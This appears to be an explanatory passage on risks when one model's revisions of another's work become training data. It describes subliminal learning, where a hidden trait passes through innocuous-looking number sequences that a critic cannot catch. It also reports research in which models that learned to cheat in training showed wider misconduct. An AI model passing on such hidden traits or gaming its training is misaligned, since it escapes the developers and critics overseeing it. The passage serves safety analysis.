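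### When the fixer's output becomes training data

Some developers train the writer on revised answers, as in Constitutional AI. A fixer's traits may then pass to the writer even when every revision looks sound. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this kind of transfer subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model, the student, only on the numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes expressed enthusiasm for cats.

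A critic that reads the numbers has nothing to object to, because they contain no reference to cats. The trait passes from teacher to student mainly when the two models had the same weights before their separate training. According to Cloud and colleagues, imitating any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including those behind the unrelated trait. The same adjustments don't have the same effect in a model that started with different weights.

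Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

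If the effect does occur in revision loops, using the same model as writer and fixer carries a risk that starting a new session can't remove, because the weights stay the same. A fixer with different starting weights would reduce this risk, even if it were no better at repairs.

The writer can learn cheats that are visible in the training data from any fixer, even one with different starting weights. A critic from another developer may miss these cheats too if the two models' errors have become more alike. The damage may also spread beyond the original task. Faisal reports research published by Anthropic in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misconduct. A developer therefore needs to remove the cheats before training on revised work, which requires a critic that recognises and reports them.
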